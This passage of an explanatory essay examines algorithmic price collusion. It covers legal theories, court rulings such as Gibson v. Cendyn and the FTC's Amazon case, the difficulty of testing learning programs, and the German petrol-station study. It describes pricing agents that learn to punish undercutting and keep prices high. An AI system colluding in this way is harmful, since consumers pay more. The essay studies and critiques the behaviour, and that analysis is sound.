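| **Digital Eye** | Separate learning programs find that collusion pays | A simulation shows whether the program systematically converges on rewards and punishments |
| **Hub-and-Spoke** | Rivals delegate pricing to the same outside program | The subscribers' average price rises as more firms subscribe |

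Courts have so far not accepted this theory. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that competitors do not form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. In the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon over a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie, the court treated the practice as a single firm's conduct. According to Sethi, the court considered such conduct unlawful under the Federal Trade Commission Act only if anticompetitive intent was shown. Human intent can therefore still decide a case, although Sethi thinks that finding an unlawful agreement should not require it.

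The test for learning programs is also harder to carry out than Sethi assumes. A court would need to calculate profits as well as watch prices, and the result could change with the amount of exploration and the prices that the simulation allows. Two memoryless agents that reach high prices through a failure to learn would pass, because there would be no rewards or punishments for the test to find. Sethi may be right about what the law should prohibit, but the theory depends on courts being able to tell collusive programs from competitive ones, and the experiments give reason to doubt that they can do so reliably.

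### What petrol prices can show

Data from real markets can show that prices rose without showing which mechanism raised them. In the best-known study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu examined German petrol stations as algorithmic pricing spread among them. According to *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), they found that adoption raised margins only at stations with competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted.

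This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. But many mechanisms that need two programs would produce the same pattern. The programs could have learned to punish undercutting, stopped exploring too early, or run price experiments that moved together. *Pricing with algorithms* offers another explanation, in which firms choose programs that respond to each other automatically. In its model, collusion is inevitable if the programs react quickly enough.

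Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data record only what a particular group of programs does in normal play. An accidental price cut, such as one caused by a data error at one station, could serve as a natural forced deviation and might show whether rivals respond and whether the cut was profitable. Investigators would still need access to the programs' training to learn why they respond that way, and to the firms' records to learn why anyone chose those programs.
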